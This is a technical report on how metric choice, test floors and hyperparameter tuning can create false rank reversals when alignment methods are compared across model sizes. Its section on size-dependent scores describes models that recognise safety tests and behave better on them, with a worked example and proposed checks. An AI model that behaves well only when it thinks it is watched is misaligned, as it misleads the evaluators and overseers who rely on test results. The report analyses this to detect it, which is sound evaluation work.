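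If it did, SimPO's fall to fourth place is partly an artefact. If a problem counts as solved when either rule accepts the answer, each model's score is at least the higher of its two scores, which is 85.8% for SimPO, 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO and 80.3% for SFT. These minimums are in the same order as the strict scores, with SimPO 5.5 points ahead of SFT. The actual scores could be higher and in a different order, so flexible extraction weakens the case for the inversion but doesn't refute it.

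At 3B, the two rules disagree about whether training helped at all:

| Model at 3B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |

At 3B, SFT gains 7.4 points over the starting model under strict match and loses 18.6 under flexible extraction. The three methods keep their order, but the starting model moves from third of four under strict match to first under flexible extraction. Format doesn't fully explain SFT's result at 3B, since even its flexible score is 11 points lower than at 1.5B. For the 7B starting model, Li gives only the strict score, so SFT's 0.6-point gain at that size, the main source of the swing between the sizes, could look quite different under flexible extraction.

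Strict match is better for a developer whose software will reject any answer in the wrong format, while flexible extraction, once it works properly, is better for finding out which method produces better arithmetic.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

A metric can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task takes L steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. The whole answer is right only if every step is right, so the exact-match score is $p^L$.

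| Chance of getting a step right | Wrong steps in 10 | Exact match, 5 steps | Exact match, 10 steps | Exact match, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 3 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 2 | 32.8% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 77.4% | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 74.0% |

With 30 steps, the score stays near zero as p increases from 60% to 80%, but rises from 4% to 74% as p increases from 90% to 99%.

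This argument became well known in 2023 through Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Earlier researchers had reported emergent abilities, which are absent in small models, appear abruptly in larger ones, and cannot be predicted from the small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the observation that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N. If the loss follows a power law, the chance of getting a token right is

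$$p(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

and exact match on L tokens is roughly $p(N)^L$. The number of wrong tokens, $L(1 - p(N))$, improves gradually over the same range. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, which the paper concedes, but the curves have the right shape.

They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also found that more than 92% of earlier claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics: exact string match, or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

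The same distortion affects comparisons between methods. Suppose method A gets each step right 2 percentage points more often than method B at every model size, and the task has ten steps. When B gets 60% of steps right, A's lead in exact match is 0.2 points. The lead grows to 8.6 points when B is at 90% per step, and to 16.7 points at 97%. A researcher with a practical margin of 5 points would conclude that A's advantage appears only in large models, although its lead per step never changed. In this simple case, A still ranks above B at every size.

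### Do any jumps survive a continuous metric?

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same data and compared their benchmark scores with their pretraining loss instead of their size. On four of twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the models performed no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. After that, scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

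To check whether accuracy had caused the bend, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Both metrics also improved once the loss had dropped below a threshold.

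Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task, so the score's slight improvement before the threshold does not necessarily support the mirage argument. A model that guesses among four options and puts 100% probability on its guess is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% is no better at identifying the answer, but its Brier score is 0.75. A smooth curve can therefore show a model becoming less overconfident while it is still guessing.

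*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticizes the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 points.

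*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of training runs when they replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

The dispute is still open. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it, and cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to do a task. If a model gets four of the five digits in a sum right, it scores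 80% on per-digit accuracy but zero on exact match, and exact match is the more relevant metric for someone who needs the correct sum.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions are changed. The same standard works for rank reversals.

### Which changes of metric can change an order

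Let $x_{A,i}$ be method A's success rate on item i, and $\bar{x}_A$ its average over all n items. If f is a strictly increasing function, then

$$\bar{x}_A > \bar{x}_B \iff f(\bar{x}_A) > f(\bar{x}_B)$$

so a transformation of the averaged score can neither create nor remove a rank reversal. Taking logarithms or log-odds of the two averages leaves the winner unchanged at every size.

An increasing transformation of the average scores can change whether the gap between two methods seems to grow or shrink with model size. Suppose method A leads method B by 90% to 80% at the small size and by 98% to 94% at the large one. The gap narrows from 10 points to 4, but in log-odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, it widens from 0.81 to 1.14. Statisticians call such an interaction between method and model size removable, because some transformation makes it disappear. No increasing transformation of the averages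 can remove a crossover, which is a good reason to define rank reversals by the sign of the gap.

The guarantee no longer holds if the metric transforms each item before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_{A,i})$$

Suppose method A succeeds 60% of the time on each of two test items, while method B always succeeds on the first and succeeds 10% of the time on the second. A has the higher mean success rate, 0.60 to 0.55. If the user needs two successes in a row on an item, each success rate has to be squared before averaging, and B scores higher, 0.505 to 0.36. Squaring favors a method that is very reliable on some items and poor on others.

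This can produce a reversal under one metric and not the other. Suppose the rates above belong to the large models. In the small models, A succeeds 50% of the time on both items, while B succeeds 50% of the time on one and 10% on the other. A has the higher mean at both sizes. On two successes in a row, A leads by 0.25 to 0.13 at the small size but loses at the large one.

To check whether an order depends on such a choice, one can sort each method's per-item success rates from highest to lowest and compare the two lists position by position. If A is at least as high at every position, no increasing f can put B ahead. If the lists cross, some increasing f puts A ahead and another puts B ahead. In the example, the sorted lists are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, 0.1, which cross. The check needs several sampled answers per item, because a single answer gives a success rate of either 0 or 1.

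A per-step score and an exact-match score can also disagree if the methods produce answers of different lengths. Suppose A solves problems in 5 steps and B in 20:

| Size | A, per step | B, per step | A, whole answer | B, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 95% | 59% | 36% |
| Large | 95% | 99% | 77% | 82% |

Method B is more accurate per step than method A at both model sizes, but its longer answers give it more chances to fail, so it gets more whole answers right than A only at the large size. Per-step accuracy, the smooth metric, hides this reversal, even though it matters to anyone who needs correct answers. A continuous metric therefore doesn't necessarily give a more accurate comparison.

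### One attempt or a hundred

Which method looks safer in a safety test can depend on the number of attempts per prompt. Suppose a model trained with method A gives a harmful answer 2% of the time on every dangerous prompt, while a model trained with method B does so 80% of the time on 5% of the prompts and never on the others. If q is the rate of harmful answers on a prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent attempts is $1 - (1-q)^k$. The table gives the average of this chance over all prompts, which is the expected share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer.

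| Attempts per prompt | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5.0% |

With one attempt, A is twice as safe. From three attempts onwards B is safer, and by a hundred almost every prompt has got through A's defences, while B still fails only on the same few prompts. The first row applies to users who ask once, and the last row to attackers who can resend a request automatically.

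Suppose B's failures stay the same as the models grow, while A's harmful rate falls from 2% to 0.04% per answer. With one attempt, A is safer at both sizes. With a hundred attempts, B is safer at the small size (5.0% against 86.7%), but A is safer at the large size (3.9% against 5.0%). Whether a study would report a rank reversal therefore depends only on the number of attempts.

An evaluator should choose that number in advance, based on who might misuse the system. An evaluation that samples only one answer per prompt, or always takes the most probable token, cannot distinguish failures spread thinly over all prompts from failures concentrated on a few. The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the same prompt. Someone who rewords it after each refusal may do better than the table suggests.

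### Floors and ceilings

A test can't rank methods if the models fail nearly everything or solve nearly everything, because the measured order is then mostly noise.

The number of items on a test limits how low an accuracy it can detect. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, it will score zero on a 100-item test about 90% of the time, but only 27% of the time on a test as long as GSM8K. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all the GPT-3 models scored above chance, including small ones that had previously seemed unable to do the task.

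Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If a model can solve a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$, so a 4-point difference in $k$ becomes a 3-point gap in the score. Near the floor, this gap is hard to detect, because a model that only guesses has a standard error of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions.

Scores rise above the floor at different model sizes on different benchmarks. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues found that they could identify the better training data from small models' ARC Easy scores, using about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target models needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the ranking became informative only at intermediate checkpoints of the target models. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, more compute made no difference to the ranking at first,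 then steadily improved it.

Gaps between good methods shrink near a benchmark's ceiling. A method that scores 99.5% makes half as many errors as one that scores 99.0%, but on GSM8K that is a difference of only about seven problems. Faulty answer keys lower the ceiling. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably learned some of the errors. Heineman and colleagues looked at 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of the questions and found that half of these subjects were among the 20 with the worst signal-to-noise ratios. Keeping only the 16 subjects with the best ratios raised MMLU's decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though this discarded most of the test.

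Requiring a specific answer format can create an artificial floor in scores, as it did for the strict scores at 3B in the OXRL study. A ranking by those strict scores at 3B mainly shows how well each method preserved or repaired the model's answer formatting.

### Continuous proxies for small models

A common remedy for a floor is to replace accuracy with a continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. This probability can rise long before the model ever produces that answer itself. Magnusson and colleagues tried four such proxies for accuracy:

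- Correct Prob is the average probability of the correct answer.
- Total Prob adds up the probabilities of all the listed answers, right and wrong.
- Margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.
- Norm Correct Prob is the probability of the correct answer as a share of the total for all the listed answers.

They measured each proxy on small models and checked whether it predicted which training data would give the higher accuracy at 1B. On the two code benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, small-model accuracy was almost useless for choosing between datasets, while Correct Prob correctly predicted the better dataset for about 80% of pairs. On two mathematics benchmarks, one of them GSM8K, decision accuracy stayed near chance whichever metric they used for the small models.

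When Magnusson and colleagues also used Correct Prob to judge the 1B models, decision accuracy for mathematics rose above 80%. But this is a different target, because a dataset that makes correct solutions more probable may not be the one that helps a model solve more problems. They leave open whether the change is justified.

Heineman and colleagues report a similar improvement with bits-per-byte, the number of bits the model needs to encode the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. For predictions from 150M to 1B models, switching to this metric raised decision accuracy from 46% to 77% on GSM8K and from 68% to 95% on MBPP. They compute decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes, so the 77% means that bits-per-byte on small models predicts bits-per-byte on larger ones. This result is consistent with the failure in DataDecide to predict GSM8K accuracy.

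The best proxy also depends on how far the small models' compute is from the target. In DataDecide, Correct Prob and Total Prob were at least as good as the alternatives at most small sizes, but accuracy and the two proxies that penalize wrong answers tended to do better once compute was within a factor of ten of the target. Correct Prob sometimes became less reliable as the models grew.

These proxies can also bias comparisons between alignment methods, because many of the methods train directly on the quantities the proxies measure. SFT raises the probability of reference answers, which in the OXRL study were the worked solutions that come with GSM8K's training problems. Scoring the methods by the probability of similar solutions would favour SFT almost by construction. DPO's loss depends only on the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can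 fall even if both answers become less probable. Correct Prob could then count against DPO, and Margin in its favour, even if the model solves the same number of problems as before.

A proxy metric that worked for pretraining data needs a separate test before anyone uses it to compare alignment methods. The simplest test is to find a model size at which both the proxy and the real metric are well above their floors, and check whether they rank the methods in the same order. Even if they do, they may disagree at smaller sizes, where only the proxy is informative.

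### When the same score means something else at another size

A benchmark may measure different things in small and large models. On MMLU, a weak model may fail because it doesn't produce a valid option letter, and a stronger one because it lacks the knowledge. DataDecide avoids part of this problem by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, so the models don't have to produce a letter. Similarly, if larger models remember more published test questions, their scores reflect recall as well as reasoning.

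Test recognition is the most troubling version for safety research. A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. Let h be its rate of harmful answers in ordinary use, r the share of test prompts it recognizes, and t its harmful rate on those prompts. If it treats the remaining test prompts like ordinary use, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-r)h + rt$$

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 6% for method A and 8% for method B at both model sizes. The small models don't recognize any test prompts as tests, so their measured rates are also 6% and 8%. The large models recognize half the test prompts. The large model trained with A behaves the same either way, so its measured rate stays at 6%, but the one trained with B gives no harmful answers on prompts it recognizes, so its measured rate drops to 4%. The study would report that B had become the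 safer method, although A is still safer in use.

Test recognition distorts the comparison less when it affects both methods equally. If both large models recognized half the prompts and behaved perfectly on them, the measured rates would be 3% and 4%, so the gap would shrink but the order would still be right. As with a biased judge, the greater risk is that the effect differs between the methods and that this difference changes with model size. Test recognition can also hide a real reversal if a method becomes less safe in ordinary use at the large size but its models recognize the test and pass it.

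To reveal the problem, evaluators need some prompts that the models can't distinguish from real requests, such as adapted versions of actual conversations, and they need to compare the methods on those prompts at every size. Adding seeds or artificial prompts won't reveal it, and neither will transforming the scores, because none of these adds information about ordinary use. A large change in the gap between scores on realistic and artificial prompts would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that the models recognize tests, since the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Dropping the prompts on which a model mentions being tested is a weaker check, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the remaining prompts may be unusual in other ways.

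### Choosing metrics in advance

Researchers who try several metrics and report the most striking one will find too many reversals. If a pair of methods has a true gap of one standard error at both sizes, the chance of an observed reversal is about 27%. With three independent metrics, the chance of at least one is 61%. Metrics that mark the same outputs are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but it still exceeds 27%. The following procedure limits this freedom:

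1. Choose one primary metric that matches the intended use at the target size. Fix the extraction rule, the number of attempts and the treatment of invalid answers, and keep them the same for all methods and sizes.
2. Set the practical margin in the units of that metric.
3. Choose one or two secondary metrics, each to rule out a specific artefact. A second extraction rule tests for formatting effects, realistic prompts test for recognition, and a continuous score helps if the small models are near the floor.
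4. Decide how close to the floor or ceiling a score can be before the ranking at that size no longer counts. Two standard errors from chance is a reasonable minimum.
5. Claim a reversal only if the primary metric changes sign by more than the margin at both sizes. If a secondary metric disagrees, report the reversal as specific to the primary metric and say which artefact could explain it.
6. Publish the item-level results, so that others can apply a different metric.

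The OXRL reversal between SFT and SimPO passes the fifth step when strict match is the primary metric and the margin is 5 points, but the gap at 7B is only 0.7 points under flexible extraction. The reversal would therefore show that SimPO overtakes SFT at producing correct answers in the required format. Under flexible extraction, none of the six pairs that change order has a gap above 5 points at both sizes. SFT and DPO come closest, with a gap at 7B that is 0.3 points short of the margin.

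## Tuning every method fairly at every scale

The OXRL study kept each method's hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training starts, the same at every model size. The learning rate is usually the most important, and preference methods add others, such as the constant β in DPO's loss. If the best values differ between methods and shift as models grow, fixed values can produce a reversal that better values would remove.

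### How fixed settings create a reversal

Near a method's best learning rate, its score falls roughly with the square of the distance from that rate on a logarithmic scale. Lourie and colleagues use this approximation for pretraining, where it holds over a large region around the best settings. Let $d_A(N)$ be the number of factors of ten between the fixed rate and A's best rate at size N, and let $c_A$ be the points A loses when the rate is off by one factor of ten. Then

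$$g_{\text{fixed}}(N) = g_{\text{tuned}}(N) - c_A\,d_A(N)^2 + c_B\,d_B(N)^2$$

Suppose A leads B by 3 points at both sizes when both methods are tuned, and each method loses 8 points when its rate is off by a factor of ten. The fixed rate is ideal for both methods at the small size, but at the large size it is ideal only for B, and A needs a rate ten times lower. With the fixed rate, A leads by 3 points at the small size and trails by 5 at the large one. If both methods had needed the lower rate at the large size, both would have lost 8 points and A would have kept its lead.

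How much the best learning rate changes with scale can depend on details that look minor. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives that the best rate for LoRA is inversely proportional to either the model's width or the square root of its width, depending on which of LoRA's two matrices starts with random values and how the training code scales their product. Making a model five times as wide would therefore divide the best rate by 5 or by about 2.2. But *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA rate stayed near 0.001 from 0.6B to 32B parameters in two model families, so the predicted shift does not always appear.

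Methods can also need very different learning rates at the same model size. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA. After tuning, all ten scored about 37% on commonsense questions with a 1B Gemma model, but LoRA-GA needed a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. Comparing them all at a single rate could easily have made one look better than the rest.

### Which method is best, and for whom

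A developer who won't tune a method needs to know which one performs best at its published settings. A team that can do only 16 training runs needs to know which method scores highest after 16 attempts. A researcher who wants to know whether one loss is better than another has to tune both methods until further tuning no longer helps, then compare them. The answers can differ, even for the same two methods on the same model.

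For example, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned eight preference methods under one protocol. One was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), whose published form combines SFT and preference learning in a single stage. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, correcting for answer length.

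- In its published one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons, while DPO after a separate SFT stage won 23.4%.
- In the main comparison, where both methods followed a separate SFT stage and both had a tunable β, ORPO's best configuration won 28.3% and DPO's 26.8%.
- In the same comparison, the average of the three best configurations was 25.7% for ORPO and 26.2% for DPO.

ORPO's lead in the main comparison therefore depends on one very good configuration, and a team that tried fewer configurations might have preferred DPO. The lead is also only 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Anyone who claims that two methods change order with scale should specify which of the three questions they are answering, because a reversal at published settings can disappear after tuning.

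### Eight preference methods with the same setup

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained all eight methods in the same two stages, first SFT and then the preference loss alone. They also added a β to the two methods that lacked one, ORPO and ASFT. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score at 8B by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B Llama model, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, to 87.2%. Without β, ASFT would have looked far worse at summarization than the other seven methods, which scored between 90.2% and 92.6%.

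The general instruction-following experiments used a 3B and an 8B Llama model trained on the same data. The table shows each method's best AlpacaEval score. "Pairwise" methods learn from the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, while "pointwise" methods push each answer's score up or down separately.

| Method | Type | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 |
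| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 |

From 3B to 8B, DPO drops from first to fourth and 11 of the 28 pairs of methods change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of only 0.21. These changes are weak evidence of reversals because all eight methods are within 1.1 points of each other at 3B, and each score has a standard error of about half a point. The clear change is in the pairwise methods' average lead, which grows from 0.5 points at 3B to 5.1 at 8B. Mistral 7B shows the same split between pairwise and other methods as the 8B Llama model.

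Tests on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 gave a similar result. At 7B, the tuned methods averaged between 28.4% and 30.2% over six benchmarks, with no clear gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. At 14B, the pairwise methods scored 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. The researchers suggest that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt. They think this matters mainly when a task is moderately difficult for the model, which would explain why the methods differ only at some sizes.

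The protocol still tunes some methods more than others. At 8B, SimPO got 7 configurations (all at one learning rate, with different values of β) while NCA got 36. The published AlpacaEval scores are also the highest from a search on AlpacaEval itself, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all configurations were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.8 points, the best of 7 would be too high by 1.1 points on average, and the best of 36 by 1.7. This is too small to explain a 5-point difference between the two types, but it is about half the size of the differences among the pairwise methods.

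Some of the best settings were also at the edge of the search range. For the 14B Qwen model, seven of the eight methods did best at the lowest of the four learning rates, and SimPO did best at the highest β. Better settings may lie outside the range, so even these scores may be lower than the methods would reach if fully tuned.

### Does tuning get easier as models grow?

Lourie and colleagues studied this for pretraining. They trained models from 4M to 268M parameters with random configurations of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They measured loss in bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each character of unseen text. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4M parameters and 28.1% at 134M.

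The same number of trials therefore tunes a small model less thoroughly. With four random configurations, the chance that at least one falls within 0.1 bits of the best loss is 28% at 4M and 73% at 134M. Reaching 73% at 4M takes 16 configurations.

Trying too few configurations at each model size can hide a regular relationship between size and loss. Lourie and colleagues tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

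They also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which the settings matter near the optimum. It fell to about one in the larger models. After M random trials, the distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Quadrupling the number of trials therefore halves that distance if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1.

Giving every method the same number of trials at every size can still produce a false reversal. In a made-up example, method B beats method A by 4 points at both sizes when both are fully tuned. A bad configuration lowers either method's score by 10 points. Half of A's configurations are good at both sizes, but only 8% of B's are good at the small size and 28% at the large one.

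| Trials per method | A's average lead, small model | A's average lead, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2.5 | −1.9 |
| 16 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| 64 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

With 4 trials, B seems to overtake A as models grow, but only because a short search finds a good configuration for B more easily on larger models. A team that can never run more than 4 trials would still be right to use A on small models and B on large ones.

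Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization layers placed before each block (pre-norm) and after each block (post-norm). Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, even though they tried about 512 configurations of it at both 4M and 34M, four times as many as for pre-norm. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. Whether post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm depends on how one extrapolates the curves, so its disadvantage may partly be a tuning problem.

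All these results come from pretraining, and alignment training may behave differently. It starts from a trained model, the runs are short, and too high a learning rate can destroy abilities the model already has. Researchers also judge alignment methods by accuracy or safety scores, which need not follow the training loss. The largest model in the study had 268M parameters, about half the size of the smallest one in OXRL.

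Evidence from alignment itself is mixed. In the Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality depended on the ratio of learning rate to β in much the same way at 3B and 8B, which suggests that settings carry over. In the Qwen models, four of the eight methods did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at 7B, but none did at 14B.

### One learning rate for all of OXRL

Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method at every size, and a β of 0.1 for all four preference methods. That learning rate is reasonable for full fine-tuning on preferences, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found their best rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. But it seems very low for SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran their SFT stage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* puts the best rate near 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻³ for LoRA.

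By these last figures, Li's learning rate for SFT was about 30 times too low at 1.5B and 1,000 times too low at 7B, where the study switched to LoRA. These factors are rough because the best rate also depends on the data and the batch size. Still, a rate that is far too low leaves a model close to where it started, which could explain SFT's 0.6-point gain at 7B and therefore most of the swing between SFT and SimPO.

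The learning rate can make a difference of this size. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a 7B Llama 2 model trained with LoRA averaged 77.6% accuracy at its best learning rate and 66.2% at a quarter of that rate. This 11.4-point difference is larger than SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT at 7B.

One objection is that SimPO and DPO gained 10 and 8 points at 7B with the same low rate, so the LoRA matrices clearly learned something. But preference methods may need a lower rate than SFT. If their best LoRA rate is also about 33 times their best rate for full fine-tuning, as *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found for SFT, it would be around 10⁻⁵ for SimPO. Li's rate would then be 10 times too low for SimPO but 1,000 times too low for SFT.

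Li's SimPO settings are also unusual. SimPO's loss gets small only after the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β, where γ is SimPO's constant, not the effective number of hyperparameters. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5. Li's values, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, give a ratio of 5, so each token of the chosen answer would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as a token of the rejected one, compared with 1.6 times at the recommended ratio.

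This might be why SimPO came last at 1.5B, though it came first at 7B with the same values. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the best β for SimPO was 20 instead of 0.1, tuned SimPO came last of the eight methods on GSM8K at 7B, with 78.9% against 83.0% for DPO. In OXRL, SimPO led DPO by 2 points at that size. The two experiments differ in training data, starting model and whether the models sampled their answers, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect that SimPO is generally the best method at 7B.

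In the side experiment with 20 DPO variants, Li justifies using published default settings by arguing that most practitioners use them and that tuning every variant would take too many runs. That is a fair reason to compare methods at their defaults. But the main comparison does not quite do that either, because it runs SimPO with a shared learning rate and a ratio ten times the recommended one, neither of which is SimPO's default.

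### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

OXRL's ranking changes at 7B, where Li switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA, so LoRA could have caused the change. To test this, Li also trained three of the methods with LoRA at 3B. The scores are for strict match.

| Method | 3B, full | 3B, LoRA | 7B, full | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.4 | 18.0 | not run | 76.4 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 16.0 | not run | 83.9 |
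| SimPO | 6.9 | 6.9 | not run | 85.8 |

Li argues that LoRA made almost no difference at 3B, so it probably doesn't explain the inversion at 7B. The best evidence is that, with LoRA at both scales, SFT leads SimPO by 11.1 points at 3B but trails by 9.4 at 7B.

The argument assumes that LoRA's effect is the same at both sizes. Li lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning at 7B, so the study, as Li admits, can't fully separate scale from LoRA. The strict scores at 3B are also near the floor, so a method that looks unaffected by LoRA there might still be affected where arithmetic determines the score. Li reports no flexible-extraction scores for the 3B LoRA runs, but could calculate them from the saved outputs.

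SFT's LoRA score at 3B, 18.04%, matches the score Li lists elsewhere for SFT with full fine-tuning before the seed repair. SimPO also scores 6.90% with both techniques. LoRA and full fine-tuning train different parameters, so it would be surprising if two of the three methods solved exactly the same number of problems either way. Perhaps the same results ended up in both columns, or the LoRA setting did not take effect.

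If LoRA learns very little from SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 3B model should have stayed near its starting score of 10.7% instead of reaching 18.0%. The 3B result is therefore the best evidence that the learning rate was high enough, but only if the run actually used LoRA.

The run times suggest that something else may have changed too. SFT took 14 minutes at 1.5B, 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B. The same training shouldn't take 27 times as long on a model with little more than twice as many parameters, especially with LoRA. The 7B runs may have trained on more data or used the hardware differently. Li released the configuration files, so other researchers can check.

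Any comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also needs its own tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds for each technique. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points. But on the validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, a larger gap than full fine-tuning's lead. Full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best.

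Running LoRA at 1.5B would be more informative than the check at 3B. The models at 1.5B mostly used the right format, and a run takes only minutes.

### A fair tuning procedure

1. Fix the search space before training. All methods share the same range of learning rates, and each method's own settings get a range wide enough to include the published values. Use the same ranges at every size. If a best value lies at the edge, widen the range for every method and search again.
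2. Give every method the same number of random trials at every size. A method with more settings gets no extra trials, because the difficulty of tuning it is part of its cost.
3. Use the same training technique at every size, or run both techniques at a size where scores are well above the floor.
4. Choose the best configuration on tuning items that are not in the test. For GSM8K, one could set aside 1,000 of the 7,473 training problems and leave the 1,319 test problems untouched until the end.
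5. Retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds and report only those runs. The winning trial was probably a little lucky, and its score would carry that luck into the comparison.
6. Publish every trial, including the failures, and plot the best score against tuning effort.

The plot in the last step is a tuning curve. Let F(x) be the share of random configurations that score x or less. The best of k trials is at most x only if all k are, which has probability $F(x)^k$. Setting this to one half gives the median best score after k trials:

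$$m(k) = F^{-1}\big(2^{-1/k}\big)$$

The median best score from a random search is the median of all scores for one trial, the 84th percentile for 4 trials, and the 96th for 16. A researcher can therefore run one search and use its scores to estimate the result of every smaller one.

If the curves of two methods cross, the better method depends on the budget. Comparing their curves at the same k for both model sizes shows whether the methods change order with scale at equal effort. A claim about fully tuned methods requires all the curves to be flat by the end of the search, because if one is still rising, a longer search might change the winner.

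A curve from a small search is uncertain, particularly at the right-hand end, where it depends on the few best trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), an earlier paper by Lourie, Cho and He, derives confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once, without assuming how scores are distributed. The paper also provides a software library for calculating them. If the bands for two methods overlap at the planned budget, the search was probably too small to show which is better.

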